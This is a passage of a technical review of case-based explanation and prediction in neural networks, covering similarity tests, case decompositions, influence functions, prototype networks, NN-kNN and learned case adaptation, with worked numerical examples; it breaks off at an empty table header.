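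### Tests that look inside a class

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, designed tests that reveal this problem. They compared 14 ways to measure the similarity between a query and a training case on image, text and tabular data. They repeated each test ten times with 500 test inputs.

In the identical class test used by Hanawa and colleagues, the most similar training case must belong to the class that the network predicted. This is very close to agreement with one neighbour. They treat it as a minimal requirement for a plausible explanation and do not claim that it measures faithfulness. To check faithfulness, they used a separate minimal test, replacing the trained network with a randomly initialised one. If the ranking of the training cases stays much the same, the similarity measure cannot depend on what the network has learned. Distances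 between raw inputs necessarily fail this test because they do not use the network.

In their third test, they randomly merged the classes of a dataset into two groups, trained a network to tell the groups apart, and checked whether the most similar case came from the same original class as the query. If cats and trucks are both in group 1, a truck has the same label as a cat but would not be a convincing explanation for it. The random same-class twin would do badly on this test.

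The measure that did best was the cosine similarity between gradients, which are the changes to the network's weights that would make it fit each case better. On average, it found the right class for 99.6% of queries and the right original class for 75.3%. Ordinary distance between latent features in the last hidden layer scored 88.0% and 63.1%. On the original classes, it did no better than distance between raw inputs, which scored 64.4%, though results varied widely between datasets.

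Hanawa and colleagues also worked out why gradients did so well on the class test. A gradient contains the difference between the network's predicted probabilities and the case's label, and for two cases with the same label, these differences can never point in opposing directions. When they used only this part of the gradient, it performed at around chance on the original classes. Label information therefore made the class test easy but did not help to choose among the cases within a class.

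COLE was not among the 14 measures. It would probably score above chance on the original classes, because its vectors also contain information about individual features, but the agreement scores cannot show by how much.

### Dividing a decision among all the training cases

A twin shows a handful of neighbours. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, a preprint from July, instead try to divide the network's decision among all its training cases. They start from Case-Based Decision Theory, which Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1995. In this theory, a person facing situation x judges each possible action a by how well it turned out in past cases:

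U(x, a) = ω₁(x)r₁(a) + … + ωₙ(x)rₙ(a)

Here rᵢ(a) is the return of action a in case i, and ωᵢ(x) ≥ 0 is the relevance of that case to the present situation.

To get a similar sum from a network, Yan and colleagues freeze the trained network and take φ(x), the latent features of its last hidden layer. For each action, they fit a linear model by least squares that predicts the returns from these features. Some algebra turns the model's score for an action into α₁(x)r₁(a) + … + αₙ(x)rₙ(a), where the coefficient of case i is

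αᵢ(x) = φ(xᵢ)ᵀ G⁻¹ φ(x)

G is the matrix φ(x₁)φ(x₁)ᵀ + … + φ(xₙ)φ(xₙ)ᵀ, which records how large the latent features are over the training set and how they vary together. Without G⁻¹, the coefficient would be the dot product of the two latent feature vectors. G⁻¹ corrects for features that are large everywhere or that duplicate one another. The coefficients are the same for every action, and only the returns differ. In a choice between actions a and b, case i contributes αᵢ(x) × (rᵢ(a) − rᵢ(b)), which supports a if positive and b if negative.

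Suppose three stored houses have latent features (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) and sold for 300,000, 400,000 and 120,000. For a query with features (1, 0), the coefficients are ⅔, ⅓ and −⅓, and the fitted price is 200,000 + 133,333 − 40,000, or about 293,000. The third coefficient is negative because the coefficients have to rebuild the query's features from those of the stored houses. The second house's term adds some of the second feature, which the query lacks, and the third house's term cancels it. If the third house had sold for 30,000 more, the estimate would fall by 10,000, so an estate agent could not present that house as a comparable, even though the arithmetic is correct.

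Yan and colleagues accept this point and say that the coefficients count as relevance weights in the theory's sense only if none of them is negative. All 250 inputs they checked, from a task about bidding in an electricity market, had negative coefficients. On average, 44% of an input's coefficients were negative. Setting these to zero might solve the problem, and the preprint derives a limit on how much that could change the scores. But the limit was typically 54 times the winning action's lead over the runner-up, which is too large to show whether the decision would stay the same.

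#### When the fitted model must choose the same action

The sum describes the fitted linear model, and the network may score the actions differently, so Yan and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for both to choose the same action. Let ε be the largest difference, over all the actions, between the network's score and the fitted score. If the fitted model's best action leads the second best by more than 2ε, the network must choose that action too. The lead must exceed 2ε because the network could score the best action ε lower than the fitted model does and the second best ε higher.

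In one bidding example, the fitted scores were 14.062 for a low bid, 6.068 for a medium one and −2.596 for a high one, while the network's were 13.908, 7.353 and −2.357. The low bid's fitted score leads the medium bid's by 7.994, and the largest difference between the fitted and network scores, ε, is 1.285. The lead is more than 2ε, or 2.570, so the condition holds, and both models choose the low bid.

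The condition held for 95.5% of inputs in the bidding task, 91.9% in a task based on the Adult Census data and 79.9% in one based on credit defaults. The fitted model and the network chose the same action for 99.2%, 98.3% and 95.3% of inputs, respectively. The proof is sound but less useful than it looks, because computing ε for a query requires the network's own scores, which already show which action the network prefers.

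The high match is also unsurprising because the last layer of these networks was already a linear model, fitted during training to the same returns by the same squared-error criterion. Fitting a new linear model to the same latent features mostly repeats that step. Any least-squares prediction can be written as a weighted sum of the training outcomes, whatever the features are, so writing the prediction this way is not evidence that the network reasons from cases.

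Another difficulty is that a user who saw only the cases listed in the bidding example would draw the wrong conclusion. Yan and colleagues list three supporting and three opposing cases for the low bid, and together these six contribute −0.70, which favours the medium bid. The low bid wins because the other 13,426 training cases add 8.70. Choosing a few examples from a ranking of the whole training set is a separate problem, and *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to score selections of 1, 5, 10 and 25 examples.

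#### The same choice with different support

In the preprint, Yan and colleagues also compared the bidding network with an explicit case-based model, separate from both the network and the fitted model described above. This model combined the returns of the 50 most similar training cases using non-negative weights. It chose the same action as the network for 95.9% of inputs. But for the aggressive bid, one of the three actions, the network's scores and the case-based model's support scores had a correlation of only 0.112.

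So a network and a case-based program can nearly always reach the same decision while evaluating an option quite differently. This could also be true of a twin with an agreement of 0.96. The result should not carry too much weight, because it concerns one action, and two models can disagree about an option neither would choose and still make the same decisions. The task is also partly artificial, because the researchers constructed the market prices and returns, although the electricity loads are real data from 2017.

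The cases with the largest coefficients also change more easily than the decisions. On a controlled benchmark, Yan and colleagues repeated the decomposition at several points during training. Halfway through, the fitted model already chose the same action as the network for 98.5% of inputs, but only about 25 of its top 30 cases were also in the final top 30. Adding random errors to the training returns had a similar effect. With errors a fifth as large as the normal spread of the returns, the fitted model still matched the network's choice 96.4% of the time, but about six cases dropped out of the top 30.

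### Which cases shaped the network

A twin retrieves cases that resemble the query in ways that affect the network's decision. Influence functions and representer points also connect a prediction with training cases, but they identify the cases that shaped the network during training.

Koh and Liang brought influence functions to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The influence of a training case is how much the error on the query would grow if the network had trained without that case. Retraining for every case would take far too long, so the method estimates the change from gradients and the curvature of the training error. According to *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the case should lower the network's confidence in its prediction.

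In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) write a class score as an exact sum of terms αᵢ(fᵢ · f), one for each training case. Here fᵢ and f are the latent features of the training case and the query, and αᵢ depends on how strongly the remaining error on case i still pushes the network's weights to change. Cases with positive terms raise the score, and those with negative terms lower it. When a network mistook an antelope for a deer, the most negative cases were pictures that contained antelopes but were labelled as another animal in the scene.

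The division is exact only if training penalises large weights in the last layer and has reached a point where the gradient is zero. For an existing network, Yeh and colleagues retrain the last layer to imitate the original outputs, which took less than a minute in their CIFAR-10 test. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that representer points use only the final layer's representation, whereas influence functions take the whole model into account.

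Representer values differ from a twin in how they treat a house whose price the network predicts perfectly. Such a house has no remaining error, so its representer value is zero however closely it resembles the query, even though an estate agent would show it first. A house with a wrongly recorded price may get a very large value, which is useful for cleaning up data. Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a task with cars and horses, and found as many wrong labels by checking cases in order of their representer values as by using influence functions.

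Yan's coefficients and representer points both divide the same score exactly among the training cases. For a linear layer fitted by least squares with a penalty on large weights, Yan's method multiplies the training outcomes by coefficients, while the representer method multiplies the leftover errors by similarities. The two sums are identical but can credit quite different cases, so the score alone does not determine which cases were responsible for it.

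Yan and colleagues compared the methods on a benchmark that favoured their own. Their case contributions had a correlation of 0.600 with the reference values, against −0.023 for influence functions and 0.026 for a version of representer points. But they had generated the benchmark with a case-based rule, using 20 stored cases and a similarity measure, which is the kind of structure their method assumes. The reference values also multiply similarity by the difference in returns between two actions, and the method's scores contain the same difference. The other two methods work from leftover errors, so they had little chance of matching the reference values. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they are not proposing a general-purpose method for tracing predictions to training data, and when they deleted the ten cases that their method ranked as most supportive, the result was inconclusive.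 Even on this benchmark, their method gave some negative coefficients for every query, although the rule that generated the data had none.

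## How a network can predict by comparing the input with stored cases

When a program computes its answer from stored cases, the calculation includes a number for each case's share of the answer, so nobody has to work out afterwards which cases were responsible.

Rudin and colleagues divide such programs into two families, those that compare the query with its nearest neighbours and those that compare it with prototypes. Recent programs in both families compare latent features, because distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what a picture shows. In the simplest programs, the network learns only the features. In NN-kNN, it also learns how much each feature counts, from how far away each stored case can influence the prediction, and how large a vote that case has.

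### Nearest neighbours on a trained network's features

The simplest design starts from a trained network. The program keeps the feature extractor, runs every training case through it and stores the latent features with the labels. When a query arrives, the program extracts its latent features and runs k-NN on the stored ones. Kenny and Keane's baseline for COLE used almost the same search, but the network supplied the answer. This design is a pipeline rather than a twin because the answer comes from the neighbours.

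Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) tested this design, which they call EBE-DNN, in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier with 20 convolutional layers, froze its weights and ran k-NN on the output of each layer in turn. With k set to 10, each retrieved image counts for a tenth of the vote, so the ten images and their labels fully account for it.

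The choice of layer mattered much more than the choice of k. For a photograph of a blue car on a white background, the first layers retrieved images that were similar in colour but not much alike in shape. The middle layers retrieved cars with similar bonnets and headlights. The deepest layers retrieved mostly vehicles, some of which looked quite unlike the query. On CIFAR-10, the vote was about as accurate as ResNet18 when the features came from layer 16 or 19, but much less accurate with layer 15, where the neighbours came from several classes. On handwritten digits and clothing, the middle layers did best. Dong and colleagues had expected the deepest layers to work best, and they offer no rule for choosing a layer in advance, so users have to try several.

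They also suggest that the retrieved images give some insight into how ResNet18 classifies. This is true only in a weak sense, because their experiments compare the accuracy of the vote with that of ResNet18, and two classifiers can be equally accurate while making mistakes on different images. The ten retrieved images fully explain the vote's answer. If a program gave the user ResNet18's answer instead, the same images would be ordinary twin-system neighbours, and all the doubts about such neighbours would apply.

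An earlier method uses every layer, which removes the need to choose one. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, wanted to detect inputs for which the training data offers little support, including images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool the network. Their program works as follows:

1. Run the query through the trained network and record the output of each layer.
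2. At each layer, find the k training cases whose outputs are closest to the query's.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours, over all the layers, that have a different label. This count is the label's nonconformity.
4. Compare the count with those for a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that the network did not train on. The label's p-value is the share of calibration examples whose own count, for their true label, is at least as high.
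5. Return the label with the highest p-value.

Suppose a network has three layers, k is 5, and the query is a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Two of its neighbours are 4s at the first layer, three at the second and all five at the third, and the rest are 9s. The nonconformity of "4" is then 5, and that of "9" is 10. If ten calibration images have counts of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 11, three counts are at least 5 and one is at least 10. The p-values are therefore 0.3 for "4" and 0.1 for "9", so the program predicts "4".

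The program also reports a confidence and a credibility for its answer. Confidence is 1 minus the second-highest p-value, here 0.9, and credibility is the highest p-value, here 0.3. Confidence is high because no other label has much support, and credibility is low because seven of the ten calibration images had fewer neighbours with conflicting labels. An ordinary network's SoftMax output cannot distinguish weak support for the other labels from strong support for the predicted one, since its probabilities always add up to one even if the input resembles nothing in the training data.

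Apart from ties, the p-values don't change which label is predicted. A label with fewer dissenting neighbours can never have a lower p-value, so the prediction is the label with the most neighbours over all layers. The calibration set does affect the credibility score. Average credibility was below 10% on images that Papernot and McDaniel had rotated or otherwise distorted, and on images from classes missing from the training data. The network's own SoftMax confidence on these images was between 20% and 50%. On normal test images, the neighbours' vote was almost as accurate as the network on MNIST (99.1% against 99.2%) and slightly more accurate on house numbers and traffic signs.

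The vote is hard to use as an explanation. Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer, so even a four-layer network would have 300 votes, and a program that shows the user five of them has to choose which ones. The neighbours at the early layers may also share only edges or colours with the query. According to *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025), neighbours with many features may be too complex for a person to interpret directly.

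Both methods take their features from a network trained to feed an output layer. That training did not reward the network for placing similar cases close together. According to Rudin and colleagues, Salakhutdinov and Hinton had already addressed this in 2007 by training a deep network to produce features on which k-NN works well. Prototype networks also learn the points of comparison, at the same time as the features.

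### Prototypes that a decoder can draw

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built a network that compares each image with a small set of prototypes. In their version for handwritten digits, an encoder compresses the 784 pixels of an image into 40 latent features. The network stores 15 prototypes, each of which is also a list of 40 numbers. It computes the squared distance from the query to every prototype and then a score for each class:

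score = w₁d₁² + w₂d₂² + … + w₁₅d₁₅²

Here d₁² to d₁₅² are the squared distances, and w₁ to w₁₅ are learned weights that connect the prototypes to that class. SoftMax turns the ten scores into probabilities, as in an ordinary network.

Because the inputs to this sum are distances, the network works largely by elimination. The prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for class 0, so a squared distance of 2 from that prototype lowers an image's class 0 score by about 51 points, while a squared distance of 0.1 lowers it by less than 3. For a typical image, these deductions are large for every class except the right one. When Li and colleagues gave the network a handwritten 6, the three nearest prototypes all looked like 6s with differently shaped loops, and the network assigned "6" a probability of 99.99%.

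A list of 40 numbers means nothing to a user, so the network also contains a decoder, which learns to reconstruct an image from its latent features. Passing a prototype through the decoder produces a picture of it. This works only if the prototype lies in a region of the latent space where real images lie, and the training procedure encourages that by minimising four quantities together:

- the classification error
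- the difference between each training image and its reconstruction
- the average squared distance from each prototype to its nearest training image
- the average squared distance from each training image to its nearest prototype

Li and colleagues tested the last two terms by removing them from a network that predicted the viewing angle of a car in a picture. The decoded prototypes did not look like real cars when the third term was missing. Without the fourth, some prototypes were near-duplicates and the set failed to cover the data. With both terms, the prototypes showed cars at different angles but all in the same average colour. The network had evidently learned to ignore colour, which is irrelevant to the angle, and a user could see this from the pictures.

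A picture can still mislead users about how its prototype affects the prediction. One of the 15 digit prototypes looks like a 2, but its weight is −2.69 for class 2 and −4.82 for class 7. Being far from this prototype therefore lowers the score for "7" more than the score for "2". A user who saw only the picture and the distance would probably assume the opposite, and would also need the weights to follow the calculation.

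These prototypes are also cases only in a loose sense. A decoded prototype is an image the network generates rather than one that somebody wrote or photographed, though the third term keeps it close to a real one. An estate agent who worked this way would show the client a typical three-bedroom terrace instead of a house that had actually sold.

### Prototypes taken from parts of training images

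In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues (2018) found that the decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes for photographs. They left it out of their network, ProtoPNet (prototypical part network). Their main test was telling apart 200 species of bird, which may differ in a wing bar or the colour of the head, so ProtoPNet compares parts of images instead of whole images.

Its convolutional layers turn a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells, or patches, holds a list of latent features that describes roughly one region of the picture. The network has ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all, and each prototype has the same length as the list in a single cell. For each prototype, the network does the following:

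1. It computes the squared distance d² from the prototype to each of the 49 patches.
2. It converts each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
3. It keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities.

The formula gives close matches much higher similarities. Ignoring ε, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.62. Since the network keeps only the best match, a woodpecker's head counts equally wherever it appears in the photograph. A last layer computes a weighted sum of the 2,000 similarities for each species.

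The user can see the same steps. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, ProtoPNet computed a similarity of 6.499 between the bird's head and a prototypical head of that species, and of 4.392 between its wing and a prototypical wing. The display marks the matching region in the photograph, shows the prototype next to it and gives the points awarded for the match. Chen and colleagues compare the result to a scoring sheet.

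Training has three stages, which the program can repeat:

- **Learning the features and prototypes.** The program fixes the last layer's weights at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 between the prototype and every other species. It then adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes so that every training image has a patch close to some prototype of its own species and none close to prototypes of other species.
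- **Projection.** The program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same species.
- **Adjusting the last layer.** With everything else fixed, the program tunes the last layer's weights and pushes those that started at −0.5 towards zero. This makes the network rely less on arguments such as "it has the wrong wings for a sparrow, so it is a woodpecker".

Projection makes ProtoPNet case-based in the ordinary sense. It sets each prototype equal to the latent features of a patch in a known training photograph, so the picture that the user sees comes from a real case. The program makes this picture by finding the area of the photograph that responds most strongly to the prototype and drawing a box around it.

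Moving the prototypes could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that a correctly classified image stays correctly classified if the prototypes move only a little and the right species leads by a wide enough margin. With ten prototypes per species, that margin must exceed 13.8 points, whereas the woodpecker's head and wing together contributed 10.9. The proof also assumes that prototypes of other species have a weight of 0, but at this stage of training the weight is usually still −0.5. The result explains why projection tends to be harmless, but many individual predictions probably don't meet its conditions.

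A single patch may not make clear what a prototype represents. If the network matches a blue wing to another blue wing, the user cannot tell whether the colour or the shape was responsible. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) therefore illustrate each prototype with several training patches. If the patches share only a shade of blue, the user can tell that the colour was responsible. In *Toward Faithful Case-Based Reasoning Through Learning Prototypes in a Nearest Neighbor-Friendly Space*, Davoudi and Komeili (2022) instead worked on the distances, training the latent space with a probabilistic version of the nearest-neighbour rule. Researchers also disagree about whether the patches a prototype network scores as similar look similar to people.

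### The six steps of NN-kNN

Prototypes reduce the case base to a few representatives, which may not include an unusual past case that fits the query. NN-kNN keeps whole cases. Ye, Leake and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Network Implementation of CBR* as a first step towards a single network that both retrieves and adapts cases. Leake and Crandall had set out this research programme four years earlier.

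k-NN and neural networks can overlap. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) shows how to rewrite a k-NN classifier with two classes and an odd k as a three-layer network that makes exactly the same decisions. NN-kNN is instead built as a network from the start, with layers that carry out steps like those of k-NN, and is trained like any other network.

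The original NN-kNN compared the query with every stored case and worked on raw features. This suited small tables of data but not large collections of images or text. Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025) revised it in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*. The revised network makes a prediction in six steps:

1. **Sample cases.** The program picks a subset of the stored cases from each class.
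2. **Extract features.** The same feature extractor converts the query and the sampled cases into latent features. For images, it can consist of convolutional layers.
3. **Compute feature distances.** For each feature separately, the network measures the gap between the query's value and the case's value.
4. **Weight and sum them.** The network multiplies each gap by a feature weight and adds up the results to get the distance between the query and the case.
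5. **Activate the cases.** The network converts each distance into a case activation between 0 and 1, which is high for cases close to the query.
6. **Sum the class votes.** The network multiplies each activation by the weight of that case and adds the product to the total for the case's class. The class with the highest total is the answer.

Sampling saves much computation but affects which cases a user can see. In one image experiment, the network compared each query with 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. If the sample is spread evenly over the classes, the training image closest to the query has a 1 in 100 chance of being included. The activated cases still produced the answer, but "the most similar case" in an explanation means the most similar of the 500 sampled. A second run with a new sample could show the user entirely different images.

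Step 4 resembles the weighted search in a twin system, except that NN-kNN learns its feature weights as part of learning to predict. The original version could use either one list of feature weights for all cases or a separate list for each case. A single list has the usual drawback of global weights. Separate lists avoid this drawback, but 50,000 cases with 128 features each require 6.4 million weights, and the network may overfit them to individual cases.

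Ye and colleagues replaced this choice with global-local weights, which they call "glocal". The network learns a small number of shared weightings, and each case has its own mixture of them:

cw = cW · leakyReLU(GW)

GW contains the shared weightings, each with one weight per feature. cW contains the case's coefficients, one for each shared weighting, and cw is the resulting list of feature weights for that case. The function leakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero.

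For example, one shared weighting might suit the city, with 3 for parking and 0.2 for land, and another might suit the countryside, with 0.1 for parking and 2 for land. A house on the edge of town with coefficients of 0.8 for the city weighting and 0.2 for the countryside weighting would have a parking weight of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 2.42 and a land weight of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.56. With four shared weightings, the 50,000 cases need about 200,000 numbers instead of 6.4 million.

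The mixture can learn this kind of structure by itself. Ye and colleagues made an artificial dataset with two features, x and y, in which only x determines the class when x is below 100 and only y does otherwise. With two or more shared weightings, NN-kNN learned one that ignores x and another that ignores y. Adding weightings made no significant difference in the image and language tests, probably because the feature extractor's 128 features can already separate such patterns.

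The leakyReLU is meant to keep the feature weights positive or close to zero, so that a larger difference between query and case always means a larger distance. The formula does not quite guarantee this, because it applies the leakyReLU only to the shared weightings, so a case with a negative coefficient could still have negative feature weights.

### A trainable radius in place of k

In ordinary k-NN, the k nearest cases vote and the next one does not, however small the difference in distance. Training needs a smoother rule because the usual algorithm adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the error. A tiny change in a feature weight normally leaves the same k cases in the vote, so the error stays the same and does not show which way to adjust the weight.

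NN-kNN therefore gives each case a bias, which acts as a radius around it. The activation of a case depends on how far inside the radius the query lies:

case activation = σ(8a/B − 4)

Here a is the case's bias minus its distance from the query, and B is the value of every bias before training. σ is the standard sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For a case whose bias is still B, the activation is 0.982 if the query is identical to the case, 0.5 if the distance is half of B, and 0.018 if the distance equals B.

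The numbers 8 and 4 stretch and shift the sigmoid so that its whole rise fits between distances of 0 and B. Without them, a large B would put most nearby cases on the flat top of the curve, where small changes in distance have little effect and the network would learn very slowly. If training raises a case's bias by 1, the whole curve moves outwards by 1 and the case responds to more distant queries.

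Ye and colleagues give three reasons for preferring this radius to k. First, the radius excludes distant cases, whereas k-NN always returns k neighbours, even if none is close. Given a castle and a case base of city flats, k-NN with k = 5 would still return five flats. Second, the radius can differ between cases, so a typical house can cover a wide range of queries while an unusual one covers only queries nearly identical to it. Third, the network can learn the radius from data, while k is a fixed setting.

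The first advantage is limited because NN-kNN always chooses the class with the highest total, even if all the totals are tiny. If the closest case is at a distance of twice B, its activation is only about 0.000006, but it may still decide the answer. The user can tell that the castle has no real precedent only if the program shows the size of the activations. Papernot and McDaniel's credibility score shows this lack of precedent directly.

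The network still depends on k, because Ye and colleagues set B to the average distance between a case and its k-th nearest neighbour. The choice of k affected accuracy on small datasets. On Wine, with four shared weightings, accuracy was 0.972 with k at 1 and 0.843 with k at 5. If k is too small, nearly all the activated cases have the right label and the network makes too few mistakes to learn from. If k is too large, cases from many classes are activated together and pull the weights in conflicting directions. Ye and colleagues advise choosing k so that most, but not all, of a case's k nearest neighbours share its label.

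Training therefore adjusts the shared weightings and each case's coefficients, bias and case weight, and it can also adjust the feature extractor. Training the extractor jointly seems to matter for images, since NN-kNN with a frozen extractor was less accurate than plain k-NN with the same features. The network tended to overfit the biases and case weights early, before the rest of it had learned much, so Ye and colleagues trained them ten times more slowly than the shared weightings.

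Adding a case is harder in NN-kNN than in plain k-NN. Plain k-NN only stores the case, but NN-kNN also needs coefficients, a bias and a case weight for it. Ye and colleagues suggest copying the feature weighting from similar cases that the network has already trained on, but they have not yet tested this.

### A vote among three cases

For example, suppose that B and all the biases are 4, every case weight is 1, and three stored cases lie at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the query. Case 1 belongs to class A, and cases 2 and 3 belong to class B.

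| Case | Class | Distance | Bias minus distance (a) | Activation | Vote with a case weight of 1 | Vote if case 2 has a weight of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 3 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 3 | B | 3 | 1 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |

With equal case weights, class A wins by 0.881 to 0.619. Plain k-NN would also choose A with k = 1, but with k = 3 it would choose B by two votes to one. NN-kNN chooses A because the nearest case counts for more than the other two combined.

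If the network has learned a weight of 1.6 for case 2, its vote rises to 0.8 and class B wins by 0.919 to 0.881, even though the query and the distances are unchanged. Any weight above about 1.52 reverses the answer. A user who saw only the three cases and their similarities would find a close match from class A, two weaker matches from class B, and the answer "B" with no apparent reason. An explanation of the vote must therefore show the case weights as well as the similarities.

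Raising the bias of case 2 from 4 to 5 would also reverse the answer, because the case's activation would rise to 0.881 and class B would have a total of 1.0. In this version, a user could see the change in the activation if the program displays it. A display of distances alone would show neither change.

The sample explanations in the 2025 paper list the most activated cases with their labels and activations, but not their case weights. In one of them, the network correctly rates the sentence "I loved looking at this movie" as "positive", the second-highest of five ratings. The top case is "I loved this film", which is labelled "very positive" and has an activation of 0.473. The next is a sarcastic remark, which is labelled "negative" and has an activation of 0.168. Ye and colleagues reasonably present the match with the top case as intuitive, but neither case has the label that the network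 predicted.

The winning votes must have come from cases that were not displayed. None of these can have an activation above 0.168, so if all the case weights were equal, it would take at least three of them labelled "positive" to outvote "I loved this film". Many weak votes can add up. Fifty cases that each lie exactly at the edge of their radius contribute 0.90 in total, slightly more than case 1 in the table, though each looks negligible alone. A short list of top cases can therefore omit the ones that decided the vote, so the program should at least show the total for each class and how much of it the listed cases account for.

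A network can also combine cases through argumentation instead of a vote. *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning* (Gould and Toni, 2025) introduces Gradual AA-CBR, which treats training cases as arguments. Cases support others with the same label and attack those with different labels, all with learned strengths. Each class also has its own argument, and the model predicts the class whose argument ends up strongest.

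## How a network adapts a retrieved case to a new input

The classifiers described so far choose among stored labels without changing them. That works if some stored case has the right answer, which is seldom true of prices. Suppose the query is a flat of 90 square metres, and the most similar stored flat has 80 and sold for 240,000. Copying that price doesn't account for the extra ten square metres. Averaging several neighbours helps if some are larger than the query and some smaller, but if the query is the largest flat in its area, the neighbours are all smaller and pull the estimate down.

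Case adaptation, which allows for such differences, can involve much more than changing a price. *Robust Adaptation, Machine Learning Driven Adaptation, and Their Implications in Case-Based Reasoning* (Ye, 2022) gives the example of CHEF, a cooking program from 1989. To turn a chicken stir-fry into a beef one, CHEF may swap the ingredient and change the order of the steps so that the beef is fried before the vegetables, which would otherwise go soggy. The networks below attempt only the simplest kind of adaptation, changing a number or a class label.

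Adaptation rules used to come mostly from experts. Leake, Ye and Crandall (2021), in *Supporting Case-Based Reasoning with Neural Networks*, write that good rules were so hard to produce that many CBR applications left adaptation out and only retrieved cases for a person to use.

### Learning from pairs of cases

The case difference heuristic, which Hanney and Keane introduced in 1996, derives rules by comparing two stored cases and attributing the difference in their solutions to the difference in their problems. In *Learning Adaptations for Case-Based Classification*, Ye, Leake and colleagues describe two otherwise very similar apartments, one with carpet and one with a wooden floor. The one with the wooden floor rents for $200 more. The program stores the rule that going from carpet to wood adds $200, and applies it when a query differs from its retrieved case in the same way.

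One pair doesn't show whether wood adds $200 or a percentage of the rent, or whether it adds as much in a basement as in a penthouse. A person usually had to decide. Craw, Wiratunga and Rowe (2006) stored the pairs and searched for one that matched the present situation in the difference and the context (the description of the retrieved case). Like any k-NN search, this needs well-chosen feature weights.

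A neural network can learn the relation without that tuning. In 2018, Liao, Liu and Chao trained one to predict the difference between two solutions from the difference between the two problems. Leake and colleagues added the context and named the result NN-CDH (neural network based case difference heuristic):

prediction = yᵣ + g(q − r, r)

Here q and r are the features of the query and the retrieved case, yᵣ is the retrieved case's solution, and g is the network that outputs the correction. To train g, the program takes pairs of stored cases, treating one as the retrieved case and the other as the query. It adjusts the weights until g's output is close to the known difference between their solutions. A case base of 1,500 has over two million ordered pairs, so the program trains on a sample. It pairs cases with their nearest neighbours and adds several thousand random pairs, from which g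 can learn larger corrections.

In the flat example, q − r is ten square metres and yᵣ is 240,000. If the retrieved flat is on the outskirts, g might return 30,000, which makes the prediction 270,000. If it is in the centre, g might return 50,000, which makes the prediction 290,000. A network that received only the difference would have to give the same correction in both places. With equal numbers of training pairs from each, the least-squares correction is 40,000, which is 10,000 too high on the outskirts and 10,000 too low in the centre.

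### Queries with no close precedent

Adaptation should matter most when no stored case is close to the query. For each query, Leake and colleagues therefore removed its nearest neighbours from the case base and trained every system on the remaining cases. One dataset held 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, with five features each, and the other held 6,629 cars and their prices. Turning makes and models into yes-or-no features gave each car 1,009 dimensions. The plain network had the same structure as g but predicted the answer from the query alone.

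| Data | Similar cases removed | Nearest case, copied | Nearest case, corrected from a stored pair | Nearest case, corrected by NN-CDH | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 100 | 1.374 | 1.175 | 0.484 | 0.409 |
| Airfoil | 400 | 2.184 | 2.522 | 1.016 | 0.864 |
| Airfoil | 500 | 2.403 | 2.593 | 1.168 | 1.267 |
| Cars | 0 | 0.065 | 0.076 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| Cars | 2 | 0.497 | 0.489 | 0.049 | 0.108 |
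| Cars | 100 | 2.039 | 1.973 | 0.256 | 0.560 |

The numbers are mean squared errors, so lower is better. On the airfoil data, the plain network had the lower error until Leake and colleagues had removed 500 cases, a third of them. On the car data, once they had removed at least two similar cases, NN-CDH's error was 44% to 62% of the plain network's. They suggest that knowledge of how differences affect the price carries over to unfamiliar cars better than general knowledge of car prices does.

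The car experiments used only 50 random queries per setting, except in the setting with nothing removed. Removing the nearest case and copying the nearest remaining one lowered the error from 0.065 to 0.040, which must be due to the draw of queries. The gap between NN-CDH and the plain network is large and appears in several settings, so it is probably real for this dataset, but the exact ratios mean little.

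### Guessing ages from photographs

Those tests used features supplied with the data. In *Applying the Case Difference Heuristic to Learn Adaptations from Deep Network Features*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tried the method on latent features instead. The task was to estimate a person's age from a photograph, using 22,578 face images from Wikipedia. A network that other researchers had trained to recognise faces turned each image into 2,622 latent features. The adaptation network took the features of two faces and predicted the difference in age.

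Ye and colleagues retrieved the nearest face in two ways. The first method added up the differences between latent features, weighting them equally. The second used a Siamese network, which passes two cases through identical feature extractors and learns a distance between the results. Here, it learned a distance that is small for people of the same age. In the tests with unfamiliar queries, they trained everything on people aged 20 to 50 and tested it on younger and older people. The table gives the average error in years.

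| Query ages | Plain network | Equal weights, copied | Equal weights, adapted | Siamese, copied | Siamese, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
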